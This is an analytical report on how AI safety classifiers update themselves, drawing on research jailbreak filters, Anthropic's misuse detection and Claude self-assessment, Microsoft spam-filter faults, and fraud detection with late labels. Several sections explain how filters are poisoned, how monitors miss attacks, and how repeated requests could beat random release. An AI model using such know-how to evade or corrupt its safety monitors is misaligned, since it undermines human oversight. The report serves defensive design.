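It is unclear whether anyone at Sangfor approves the finished version. The researchers describe everything between confirmation and release as automatic, but they write that the pace of updates now depends on how quickly threats surface and "clear release review". If a person carries out that review, Sangfor still has human sign-off, and SESG has only automated building the updates. If "release review" just means the F1 test, nobody approves the updates. The 16-hour breakdown lists no review, which fits the second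 reading, but the researchers may have left out the waiting time.

The 14 successes are therefore good evidence that software can build a working update from a human description, but much weaker evidence that a company can release one without approval. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* also doesn't report how many updates Sangfor had to withdraw, which would be the most useful number for judging how much a final review would have prevented.

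### Systems that start their own updates

Two research systems leave out the human confirmation that Sangfor kept. For the first, *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator with a customer-service chatbot, to build a filter that would notice new jailbreaks and learn to block them by itself.

AdaptiveGuard represents each prompt as a list of numbers and measures how far it is from the typical safe prompt and the typical unsafe prompt in its training data. If a prompt is too far from both, the system treats it as new and starts an update that changes only a small part of the classifier. In the researchers' tests, it recognised 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks and typically needed only two training steps to reach its best performance against a new attack.

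The approach works when attacks look strange, as with text in Base64, an encoding that turns a sentence into a string of letters and digits, but new kinds of harm often look normal. When Sangfor's researchers tested AdaptiveGuard on their six threats, it never reacted to the false claims about territory or to dangerous misinformation about physical safety. It therefore learned nothing about either and scored 18.8 and 70.1 on them, while SESG's final version scored above 99 on both. AdaptiveGuard reacted to gambling and the three jailbreak techniques, but flagged only 20–60% of the examples.

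Sangfor's researchers had an interest in the outcome, and Yang and colleagues designed their system for jailbreaks, not for new harm categories. Still, the trigger didn't fire because it detects unusual text, and a false claim in a question about hot pot isn't unusual. A system that treats everything unfamiliar as an attack would also learn to block customers who start writing in a new language. SESG's search for unfamiliar topics can't tell harmful from harmless either, so its results go to a person.

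*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system, which automates more of the process. Its filter uses three reference collections: known jailbreak prompts, summaries of attack methods, and typical chatbot responses to successful attacks. The system updates all three "without human intervention". On a schedule the user sets, such as weekly, it searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers and adds what it finds. These additions don't change any model weights, but each one counts as an update because it can change what the filter blocks.

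GuardrailAgent also learns from its own misses. It screens prompts first and then the chatbot's answers. If it lets a prompt through but blocks the answer, it stores the prompt as a candidate for its collection of known attacks. Starting with empty collections, it went from catching 3.3% of attacks at the prompt stage to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. With full collections, it caught about 93% of attacks at either stage and wrongly blocked 1.6% of harmless prompts. These were laboratory tests on older chatbots, which Chang and colleagues chose for their weak built-in protection.

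That feedback comes only from attacks that the second screen catches. The first screen missed 13.7% of prompts that produced harmful answers, and the second caught 15.9% of those. Out of 1,000 such attacks, the second screen would catch about 22, which the system would learn from, and about 115 would get past both screens without producing any feedback. Learning was also slower for attacks that another language model repeatedly rewrites, because their wording varies so much.

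Leaving people out also creates a risk that someone will corrupt the datasets the system uses. GuardrailAgent chooses datasets partly by popularity, as a rough guide to quality. Someone who published a popular dataset of "jailbreaks" with ordinary questions mixed in might get the filter to block those questions. Chang and colleagues tested one kind of attacker who adds instructions to a prompt to confuse the filter and another who rewords prompts to avoid matching known attacks. Both know about the filter, but neither tries to corrupt the datasets. Having a person check each new dataset before the system uses it would be an easy defence, and would barely slow a system that updates weekly.

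### What Anthropic says about its own updates

Anthropic has published less about its update process than Sangfor has, but its publications cover much more capable models and more serious harms. Anthropic seems to find gaps partly through human work and partly automatically. Its threat intelligence team investigates misuse, and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company used what it learned from each disrupted operation to strengthen its safeguards. The cases include cyberattacks, scams and influence campaigns between December 2025 and August 2026.

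*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method in which Claude reports on its own conversations. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to state whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has just processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words.

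Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5's self-assessments with the verdicts of a stronger classifier. With false positives held to 1%, the self-assessments caught 78% of the conversations the classifier had marked as possible misuse and 94% of those it had given high priority. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't account for misuse that both models overlook.

The method has been in use since June 2026. According to Zhang and colleagues, it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and "helped us improve our other classifiers". Their summary doesn't explain how. If the flagged conversations went straight into training data, this part of Anthropic's process would resemble GuardrailAgent's feedback loop, which trains one model on another's misses. If staff checked them first, it would be closer to Sangfor's. People do see some of the results,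 but they are reviewing customers rather than new classifier versions. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, explains that the system groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to the safety team.

According to Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, the company can often respond to a jailbreak by adjusting its classifiers within one to ten days. An attack that exposes a more basic weakness may need a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months. The choice depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works, what the fix would cost and how much it would disrupt legitimate users. Weighing these factors takes judgement and would be hard to reduce to a threshold like Sangfor's.

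Training and testing take only hours, so caution about live traffic may explain part of the one to ten days. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that when the company introduced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons in August 2025, it began with a limited share of Claude's traffic. The US National Nuclear Security Administration had spent a year testing Claude and drawn up a list of warning signs of dangerous conversations.

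People also had to decide which biology work to allow when Anthropic relaxed its biology filter in August 2026. The new version still barred dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin noted in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

None of this shows who approves a routine update. According to the 2025 report, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for investigating any change that could seriously weaken the company's safety case and correcting it within 30 days, and for reviewing the safeguards before the launch of a substantially new model. The report doesn't identify anyone who approves a retrained classifier. The published text is redacted and predates the current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, so the company may well have an approver the report doesn't mention.

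## What does spam filtering show about filters that update themselves?

Large email providers have been retraining their filters automatically for about two decades, against spammers who earn money by getting past them. Users supply the labels, so the filters don't have to rely on their own verdicts, which is the main weakness of self-labelling. A click on "report spam" gives the provider a new example of a harmful message, and a click on "not spam" gives it a harmless one. Even so, Microsoft has repeatedly released filter changes that blocked legitimate mail for days, and spammers have tried to corrupt Gmail's filter through the same two buttons.

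### How a mail filter stays current

A spam report gives the classifier a training example and counts against the sender's reputation. A reputation is a running score for a domain or server address, based partly on how people reacted to its earlier mail. In its email guidelines, Google asks senders to keep the share of their messages that Gmail users report as spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. A shop whose mail reaches 5,000 Gmail inboxes a day would hit the upper limit with 15 complaints a day.

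A sender's reputation is only useful if spammers can't pose as that sender. Providers therefore want senders to publish records that let a receiving server check whether a message comes from the domain it names. Microsoft's *Announcements*, a page for people who send mail to its free Outlook.com service, requires domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day to publish such records starting May 5, 2025.

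A domain's reputation can change without any retraining of the classifier. If thousands of people report a domain, the filter can start blocking it the same day. This is an update because it changes what the filter blocks, but nobody could approve every such change by hand. People choose the formula that turns complaints into a reputation score, and the score then updates automatically.

Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) explains that the company's business mail filter analyses the sending infrastructure, behaviour and context of a message as well as its words. In August 2025, this helped the filter block a phishing campaign (fake messages meant to trick people into giving something away, usually a password) whose code the attackers had apparently disguised using AI. The disguise left most of the other signals unchanged. Chatbot classifiers have less evidence to use. An AI company can look at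 an account's history, but Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and Sangfor's filter analyse what is in the conversation, which an attacker can freely rewrite.

User reporting is also spreading beyond email. Microsoft (2026) announced that customers on the basic plan of its Defender security product would be able to report messages in Teams, its workplace chat service, as security risks or as false positives. Organisations have to switch the feature on.

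### Why providers automate

Google reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023) that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. That volume explains why software has to judge the messages, but not why the filter would need to update without human approval, since one person could still approve a new version each morning.

The speed at which attacks change is a better argument against waiting for approval. In *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020), Google found that 63% of the malicious documents it blocked differed from one day to the next. Attackers also exploit current events. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the November 12, 2026 outage of much of Microsoft 365 to a Windows defect. Four days after the outage, Jasmin, Armer and Kale described phishing messages that used it as bait in *High volume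 phishing campaign uses Microsoft 365 outage lures* (2026). A filter whose updates waited a week for approval could miss most of a campaign like that.

Providers can also undo many of their mistakes. A filter can quarantine a suspicious message instead of deleting it, so that the recipient or an administrator can release it. Some misses can be reversed too, because Microsoft's zero-hour auto purge removes delivered messages if the filter later classifies them as dangerous. Microsoft turned it on by default for Teams in January 2026 and lets administrators review what it removes. If a bad version of the filter lets a phishing campaign through and a corrected version detects it an hour later, the provider can still remove the unopened copies.

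### Four faults in Microsoft's filters

Four incidents in 2025 and 2026 show how well that works in practice. The first three affected Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service for organisations. The fourth affected mail to Microsoft's free services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail.

| Incident | Dates (UTC) | Mail wrongly blocked | Cause given by Microsoft | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
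| EX1061430 | April 22–24, 2025 (50 hours) | Messages with Adobe links | Machine learning model confused them with spam | Reprocessed the affected links |
| EX1064599 | April 25 to May 1, 2025 | Messages from Gmail accounts | Faulty machine learning model | Returned to the previous model |
| EX1227432 | February 5–12, 2026 (7½ days) | Messages with various legitimate links | Logic error in an updated rule for links | Unblocked the links and released the mail |
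| EX1545193 | November 6–9, 2026 (65 hours) | Messages from domains without a DMARC record | Faulty update to spam enforcement rules | Rolled back the update |

In the Adobe case, Microsoft's model treated legitimate messages as spam because they resembled messages used in spam attacks. Microsoft then ran what it called "Replay Time Travel" on the affected links, which seems to mean judging them again with the fault corrected. Its security software was also flagging genuine Adobe document links as malicious, and according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, users uploaded over a thousand Adobe files to ANY.RUN, a service that analyses suspected malware. The files contained sensitive data from hundreds of companies. ANY.RUN made the analyses private to stop the leak, but strangers may already have read the files, and neither rejudging links nor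 releasing mail from quarantine could undo that side effect.

A day after that incident ended, Exchange Online began quarantining mail from Gmail accounts. *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish* (janakkhadka, 2025) describes an administrator sending the same message to two people, only one of whom received it. The other copy was quarantined. This could happen if only some servers were running a new version, though different settings for the two recipients might also explain it. The incident didn't appear at first in the administrator's list of known problems. Microsoft had restored the model's previous working version by May 1, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025).

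While they waited, administrators could write their own exceptions to let Gmail messages through. An exception stays in place after the fault is gone unless somebody remembers to remove it, and it can be a serious weakness. *Microsoft: Exceptions Let Spoofed Email Past Failed Checks* (Touil, 2026) reports Microsoft's figure that customers' exceptions applied to 63% of emails impersonating business services in September 2026. Nobody has shown that these exceptions came from earlier filter faults. Still, an update that blocks too much gives customers a reason to weaken their own protection, and rolling back the update doesn't restore it.

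The February 2026 fault lasted longest. Microsoft had updated a rule for links to catch more sophisticated phishing, but the rule flagged thousands of legitimate links. People couldn't open links in emails and Teams messages, and administrators received false warnings that someone had clicked on a malicious link. Microsoft's preliminary post-incident report attributed the fault to a logic error, according to *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026), and further bugs in its security signature systems delayed the rollback. Microsoft's closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026), told users to expect that the quarantined messages had now arrived. The mail was recoverable, but time-sensitive messages, such as an invitation to a meeting on February 6, would have been of little use by February 12.

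During the incident, Microsoft attributed the false alarms to "ever-evolving criteria" for recognising suspicious mail (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing*). The company was changing its rules because attackers kept changing their methods. An older rule would have avoided this fault but presumably missed the newer phishing.

In November 2026, Microsoft's servers refused the messages and returned them to the senders instead of quarantining them. As Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived* pointed out, recipients could not find mail that Microsoft had never delivered. Each sender had to notice an error message full of codes and send the email again. Quarantine makes errors reversible only where the filter uses it, and a provider can lose that protection by changing what happens to blocked mail,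 even if the classifier stays the same.

The faulty update refused mail from domains without a DMARC record, a public setting that tells receiving servers how to check mail from a domain. Microsoft's published rules require the record only from bulk senders, but the update also blocked single replies from small offices. *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test by DMARKOFF, a company that checks email settings. During the fault, DMARKOFF sent a message from a domain without the record to 16 mailboxes, and all 16 refused it. After the company added the most basic record, all 16 accepted the same message. Another company, MailRoute, logged its first refusals on November 5, a day before Microsoft said the fault began.

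### What the incidents leave open

These cases show that even a very experienced provider releases bad updates, but not that human sign-off would have stopped them, because Microsoft didn't say in its public explanations whether a person approved the changes. An engineer may have read the faulty link rule in February and missed the logic error, which would be evidence against relying on sign-off. Or the rule may have passed automatic tests and gone live without anyone looking at it, which would be evidence for sign-off. After the February fault, Microsoft promised to review how it deploys link rules, which could mean more human review or better tests.

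The Adobe incident may not have involved a bad update. Microsoft blamed its model but didn't mention a recent change to it. An unchanged model could have started making these mistakes when spammers began to imitate Adobe's messages. In that case, waiting for approval of a new version would have prolonged the problem.

A test using a few ordinary emails from small domains without DMARC records would have exposed the November fault before release, as DMARKOFF's 16 messages did afterwards. A person could have thought of that test, and software could then have run it on every later version. An approver who saw only a summary of the change might have missed the fault. Microsoft was already enforcing authentication for bulk senders, so the approver could easily have assumed that stricter enforcement was intended.

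How often updates fail is also unclear. AppRiver's *Users' outbound Exchange Online email messages may be incorrectly flagged as spam* (2024) records another fault, caused by a December 2024 change to the model that screens outgoing mail. Microsoft's *MO1148487* explains that in September 2025 an anti-spam service wrongly flagged links contained inside other links. That makes six known faults in two years. If Microsoft changed its filters only once a day, six bad updates would be fewer than one in a hundred, and it may change them far more often. But six is probably an undercount, because Microsoft posts incident details where only its customers' administrators can read them, and the public sees only the copies that some of them share.

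All six faults blocked legitimate mail or links, but Microsoft's bad updates are unlikely to have all erred in that direction. Customers complain when a filter blocks too much. In the February case, Microsoft was reviewing information from its support service to decide what to do next, according to an early notice copied in IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing* (2026). An update that let somewhat more phishing through would prompt no such complaints from senders, and the extra messages might look like a normal rise in phishing. The public record therefore contains a good deal of evidence about false positives and almost none about false negatives, which matter most for a safety classifier.

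### When attackers supply the training data

Spammers can influence what a spam filter learns because they write the spam it trains on and can open email accounts to label messages themselves. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, described how advanced spammer groups tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. If such an attempt succeeds, the next version of the filter learns to treat the group's messages as harmless and delivers them to everyone. People can also get a competitor's legitimate messages blocked by reporting them as spam.

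An attacker can corrupt a self-updating filter even when its training labels are correct. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, studied SpamBayes, a free filter that learns which words are typical of spam. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make it block so much legitimate mail that it became useless. The attack messages were spam and were labeled as spam, so a reviewer who checked only the labels would have approved all of them, even though their content taught the filter to block legitimate mail.

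Safety classifiers have the same weakness. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that a small share of hostile training examples can corrupt a classifier that a company retrains automatically on new jailbreaks.

Email providers and researchers have developed several defences, and a company that retrains a safety classifier could adapt most of them.

**Trusted reporters.** A provider can give more weight to people whose earlier reports turned out to be right. *Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems* (Prakash and O'Donnell, 2005) describes how this worked at Cloudmark, an anti-spam company. A new reporter starts with no trust, gains it when trusted reporters agree with their reports, and loses it when trusted reporters disagree. The system acts on a message once enough trusted people have reported it, so a thousand new accounts that agree only with each other have very little effect.

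Bursztein recommended preventing a small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. A company can cap the number of examples it accepts from each source, or give each additional report from the same source less weight.

A hypothetical example shows why a provider would want both. Suppose 600 ordinary users report a spam campaign, but the spammer controls 2,000 accounts and uses each one to report 50 of the messages as "not spam".

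| Rule for counting reports | Weight of "not spam" | Weight of "spam" | Share for "not spam" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report counts once | 100,000 | 600 | 99% |
| One report per account | 2,000 | 600 | 77% |
| One report per account, weighted by trust | 100 | 480 | 17% |

The last row gives each of the spammer's new accounts a weight of 0.05 and each established user a weight of 0.8. The cap alone removes 98% of the false reports but still leaves the spammer with a majority, because new accounts are easy to get. The trust weights remove that majority. A patient attacker can still get around them by reporting honestly for months before starting to lie, or by stealing accounts that already have a good history.

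Trust scores can also make new attacks harder to detect. The first person to report one will disagree with nearly everyone, including the filter. If disagreement lowers a reporter's score, the system gives less weight to the most useful reports. A company could wait to lower the score until somebody has examined the message, which would bring back human review, but only for disputed cases.

**Testing data before accepting it.** Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. It judges a training example by what happens to the filter after learning from it:

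1. Train a filter on a small set of messages with trustworthy labels.
2. Train a second one on the same messages plus the new example.
3. Run both on other trusted messages that neither has seen.
4. Discard the new example if the second filter does clearly worse.

In their experiments, this defense caught every message from the broad attack that made SpamBayes useless, and it didn't reject any ordinary spam. It failed against a narrower attack meant to block one particular future email. Those attack messages barely changed the results on the trusted set because nothing in the set resembled the targeted email. An attacker who wants to open one gap in a safety classifier, or get one kind of harmless request blocked, would be hard to catch for the same reason.

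Testing examples one at a time would also be slow with a large classifier. At the speed of Anthropic's training in 2025, even 20 separate tests would take ten hours or more. Companies can instead group examples by source, test each group as a batch, and then examine the individual examples in any batch that causes trouble. A hostile source is easier to spot this way than when examples from all sources are mixed together.

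If the limit for rejecting an update is measured only against the previous version, like SESG's 5-point allowance, small losses can add up. An attacker who lowered the filter's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points per batch could lower it by four points over 20 batches. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one as well prevents this. But a strict limit can make the defence reject data the filter needs, because good new examples may lower accuracy on an old test set after a real change in traffic. People have to keep the trusted set up to date, and attackers must not be able to add anything to it.

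Bursztein similarly advised companies to compare the finished version with the old one in a shadow deployment before launch, and to require correct verdicts on a curated set of attacks and normal content. Comparing the two versions can reveal a sudden shift that nobody wrote a test for. If a new spam filter delivers ten times as much mail from one group of senders as the old one, somebody should find out why before release.

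These defences are all statistical and work best with plenty of honest data. A simpler defence is to have a person check each new threat, as Sangfor does. A company that makes a few updates a month can do this, though large mail providers can't check every complaint by hand.

### Where dangerous AI requests differ from spam

Most spam filtering mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. The recipient deletes an unwanted advertisement or fetches a receipt from the junk folder. Wrongly blocked AI requests are similar, since a user can ask again after the company fixes the filter, though the user may have lost a day's work. Misses are harder to correct with a chatbot than with email. An email provider can remove a message from an inbox before anybody opens it, but a chatbot's user usually reads the answer as it appears. If that answer contains a step the user was missing for making a nerve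 agent, no rollback can remove that knowledge. Phishing falls between ordinary spam and dangerous chatbot answers, because a provider can remove the message but can't retrieve a password that someone has already typed in.

Dangerous requests are also much rarer than spam, so a company learns more slowly that an update has gone wrong. Suppose a mail filter handles a million spam messages an hour and a bad update doubles its miss rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. It now lets through 2,000 an hour instead of 1,000. If a tenth of the recipients complain, reports rise from 100 to 200 in the first hour, and an automatic alarm would almost certainly detect the increase. Now suppose an AI service receives 50 serious requests a week for help with biological weapons, and an update doubles the classifier's miss rate from 2% to 4%. Misses rise from one a week to two. Even if the company learned of every miss,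 it would need a month or two to be reasonably sure that the rate had changed.

Rarity also makes poisoning easier. An attacker needs an enormous number of accounts to have much influence on a filter that receives a million genuine examples an hour, but if it receives only 50 a week, 50 hostile ones make up half the data. However, a specialist can read those 100 examples in an afternoon. The argument that no human could keep up clearly holds for complaints from Gmail users, but it is much weaker for the most dangerous categories of AI misuse. It is stronger for common problems such as insults or sexual content, where an AI service may have enough traffic to resemble an email provider.

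The biggest difference between spam filters and safety classifiers is who reports the misses. People who receive spam didn't ask for it, so millions of them have a reason to report it, while someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon and gets it has no reason to complain. Prompt injection is a partial exception, because the user of a browsing agent is the victim and might report a strange purchase if they notice it. For most other dangerous requests, the company has to find the misses itself.

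Users complain when a safety classifier blocks something harmless, and so do attackers who pretend their requests were harmless. Almost all voluntary feedback therefore favors blocking less. A spam filter receives complaints about both missed spam and blocked legitimate mail, which roughly balance each other. A safety classifier that retrained automatically on its users' complaints would tend to become more permissive with every update, even if every complaint were honest.

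## What does fraud detection show about late and missing labels?

A recipient can report a spam filter's mistake within minutes by clicking a button, but the mistakes of a classifier that screens card payments usually take weeks to surface. The company learns that a payment was fraudulent when the cardholder notices the charge and disputes it, and the bank takes the money back from the seller (a chargeback). If the classifier blocked the payment, there is nothing to dispute, so the company may never find out whether the customer was honest. Safety classifiers also have late and missing labels, and the research on payments is a good guide to how these affect a classifier that keeps retraining.

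### How long the labels take

*TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long fraud reports took to arrive at Ant International, which processes payments for digital wallets and online shops. For payments made in April and May 2026, 66% of the fraud reports received by late October came within 30 days of the payment, 86% within 60 days and 94% within 90 days. Some banks find out sooner. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a system that blocked 30% of defrauded cards within a day of the first fraud and most of them within a week to ten days. But ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* lists a limit of 120 days for fraud disputes, so cardholders can take months to report fraud.

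Because nobody reports that a payment was legitimate, companies treat it as legitimate once enough time has passed without a dispute. Most labels for legitimate payments therefore arrive only at the end of the waiting period.

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) measured how late labels affect fraud detection, using about 55 million online card payments from 2014 and 2015. One classifier trained every day on correct labels for all of the past week's payments, which no real bank has. Another trained on labels that arrived a week late, which is still an optimistic delay. Of the payments each classifier ranked most suspicious, 63% were fraudulent for the first and 57% for the second, a modest loss.

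Sudden attacks are harder to handle when labels arrive late. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) replayed nine weeks of payments from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, with labels arriving two weeks late. A coordinated attack accounted for 206 of the 235 frauds in the eighth week, and its labels would have become usable only in the tenth week, after the test had ended. A regularly retrained classifier caught only 9 percentage points more of the attack than one that was never updated. A language model that compared each payment with the customer's recent history caught 38 points more than the never-updated classifier, without any labelled examples of the attack.

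Retraining when a drift alarm goes off doesn't solve the problem of late labels. In a simulation with Android malware, *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) found that drift alarms improved detection a lot when true labels were available immediately. When labels came a day late, classifiers without drift detection did better overall, because those retrained after alarms had learned patterns that were already out of date.

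### What a filter learns from its own decisions

Missing labels affect measured accuracy differently from late ones. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that if a delay is unrelated to the model's decisions or the true labels, the measured accuracy is only out of date. But if the model's decisions determine which labels arrive, the measurement is biased, and waiting longer doesn't fix it.

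Suppose a classifier learns that thieves often order expensive phones to a new address, and it blocks nearly all such orders. A year later, engineers retrain it on the payments that went through. That data contains very few fraudulent phone orders, so the new version treats phone orders as safe and approves the thieves' orders again. The engineers could instead keep the blocked payments in the training data and label them all as fraud. But this self-labelling would mark every honest customer the old version blocked as a thief, and the company is least likely to notice the classifier's errors among blocked payments.

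Stripe, a payment company, ran into the first problem. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud filter, described a model that did much worse than one trained in the same way a year earlier. Fraudsters had changed their methods, but Manapat attributed most of the decline to the earlier model, which had changed the data by blocking payments. Payments without labels can outnumber those with them. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used eBay training data from February 2026 that contained 2.06 million approved payments with labels and 3.91 million blocked payments without labels.

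Investigators supply some labels quickly, but they mostly check what the classifier tells them to check. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied, the classifier ranks payments that have already gone through, and investigators phone the owners of the most suspicious cards. The researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and compared several ways of using the resulting labels:

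| Labels used for training | Fraud among the most suspicious payments | Chance that a fraud ranks above an honest payment |
|---|---|---|
| All payments, a week late | 57% | 94% |
| Only payments from cards that investigators checked | 73% | 87% |
| Both, in one training set | 61% | 91% |
| Both, in two classifiers with averaged scores | 77% | 94% |

The investigators' labels are recent and mostly cover difficult cases, so they are very useful for ranking the most suspicious payments. But the classifier trained only on them was the worst at ranking payments in general. If a new kind of fraud looked like ordinary shopping, that classifier would probably rank it low, investigators wouldn't check it, and the next version would be trained without labels for it.

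Investigators could check some ordinary payments too. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, ruled this out because companies wouldn't accept investigators spending so much time on uninteresting payments. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, propose a compromise for insurance claims. An insurer would choose claims at random, but a claim with twice the predicted probability of fraud would be twice as likely to be chosen. In their simulations, a model could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud if investigators always checked the most suspicious claims, but it appeared to learn the pattern correctly with the random rule.

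### Releasing a few blocked payments at random

Random selection can also supply the missing labels on blocked payments. Suppose a company blocks 10,000 payments in a month, releases a random 1% of them and waits for disputes. Of the 100 released payments, 80 turn out to be fraudulent and 20 honest. Each released payment represents 100 blocked ones, so about 2,000 of the 10,000 blocks were wrong. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be between 1,300 and 2,900.

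The company can release some payments more often than others, as long as it records the probability. If payment $i$ had a probability $p_i$ of release, it gets a weight of $1/p_i$:

$$\text{wrong blocks} \approx \sum_{\text{released and honest}} \frac{1}{p_i}$$

In the example, this is 20 × 1/0.01 = 2,000. Engineers can use the same weights when they retrain, so the few released payments make up for the thousands that are missing.

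Manapat said Stripe did this in production. It released more payments just above the blocking threshold, where the classifier was least certain, and hardly any with the highest scores. This reduces fraud losses but can make the estimates unstable, because a payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of release counts as 10,000 payments. Stripe's accuracy figures jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day measuring period. Manapat also advised releasing or blocking a whole checkout session together, because people often try again when their card is declined.

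Random release doesn't make labels arrive sooner, and counting too early greatly inflates the estimate of wrong blocks. If fraud reports came in as slowly as Ant International's, the company in the example would know about only 52 of the 80 frauds after 30 days. The other 28 would look honest, so it would count 48 honest payments instead of 20 and estimate 4,800 wrong blocks instead of 2,000. A system that retrained on those labels would loosen the filter far too much. After 90 days the estimate would fall to about 2,500. Manapat's example allows 60 days for disputes before training.

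The selection of payments to check also has to be partly random. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried to correct for the investigators' choices afterwards by giving more weight to the kinds of payment that investigators seldom checked. The share of fraud among the most suspicious payments fell from 73% to 68% on one set of payments and from 73% to 59% on an older set. The researchers think this happened because the riskiest payments, which were the most informative, got the least weight. The same kind of correction worked when they replaced the investigators' choices with a random sample of payments above €500.

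### Why random release fails for dangerous AI requests

For a payment company, the 80 released frauds are a business expense. Manapat imagined a risk team deliberately letting through $10,000 of fraud a month. No AI company could responsibly set a similar allowance for answers about nerve agents, because it can't take those answers back.

Attackers could also exploit random releases by repeating requests. If a filter releases 1% of blocked requests at random, someone who sends the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, and a 95% chance after 300 tries. The company could make the random choice once per account instead, but attackers can open more accounts.

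An AI company would also learn less from each request it releases. A cardholder labels a released payment by disputing it. Nobody disputes a dangerous answer, so an employee would still have to read the conversation and decide whether it was harmful. Releasing a few requests in milder categories, such as insults, might be acceptable, but they would need the same review, and a reviewer could learn almost as much by reading the requests alone.

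### Labelling blocked requests without answering them

Experts can often label a blocked request just by reading it, because the label depends mainly on a written rule about content. A payment record, by contrast, doesn't show who was holding the card. Experts could read a random 100 of 10,000 blocked requests, find that 20 were harmless and estimate 2,000 wrong blocks. This is the same method as in the payment example, but the company doesn't have to answer any of the requests, and the labels might take days instead of months. If a request is ambiguous, the company can have the model write an answer and show it only to the reviewer. Even then, neither the expert nor the classifier can tell a toxicologist from a poisoner who uses the same words, so the people who write the rule have to decide how to treat both.

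Experts can look for missed harmful requests in the same way, by reading a random sample of allowed traffic, but rare harms require enormous samples. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, gives the formula for the best case, in which reviewers find no errors at all. To be 95% confident that the share of harmful requests is below $r$, they need to read

$$n = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-r)}$$

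That is about 3,000 requests for a limit of one in 1,000, and about 300,000 for a limit of one in 100,000. Reviewers can find more misses while reading fewer requests if they choose requests with higher classifier scores more often, much as Revelas and colleagues suggest for insurance claims. This won't help much with a new attack that the classifier scores as harmless.

Appeals are cheaper because users pick out the mistakes themselves. If 150 of the 10,000 blocked users appeal and reviewers agree with 120 of them, the company knows of 120 wrong blocks. It can't conclude that 80% of all blocks were wrong, since people who think they have a good case are more likely to appeal. It also can't assume that the other 9,850 blocks were right, because many honest users will just rephrase the question or give up. Appeals help find wrong blocks, but they don't measure how common they are, and they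 don't cover harmful requests that got through.

A second model can supply the missing labels. Qu and colleagues used a newer fraud model's scores as labels for payments that eBay had blocked. Compared with training on approved payments alone, this raised precision (the share of blocked money that was really fraudulent) from 50.4% to 55.2% when the system was set to catch 80% of fraud by value. When it was set to catch 90%, the gain was smaller, and the older method did better in three of the four test months. The test needed known outcomes, so it presumably covered only payments that had gone through and couldn't show whether the newer model judged the blocked ones correctly. Qu and colleagues warn against treating its scores as true labels. If the old system blocked a payment for a reason that the newer model can't detect, the mistake may carry over.

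Some companies estimate a classifier's accuracy from its own confidence, without any labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that one widely used method of this kind typically overestimates accuracy when the meaning of the data changes, which is when a company most needs an alert. A second model is therefore more useful for deciding which requests experts should read first than for replacing the experts.

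### How fast an unattended loop can correct itself

Fraud teams usually retrain their classifiers every day. If trustworthy labels take 60 days to arrive, the company will release about 60 more versions before it can properly judge the first one, and each will influence which labels the later ones get. However quickly it trains, an unattended loop can correct itself only as fast as trustworthy labels arrive. Training and testing a safety classifier can take only hours, so waiting for labels can easily take longer.

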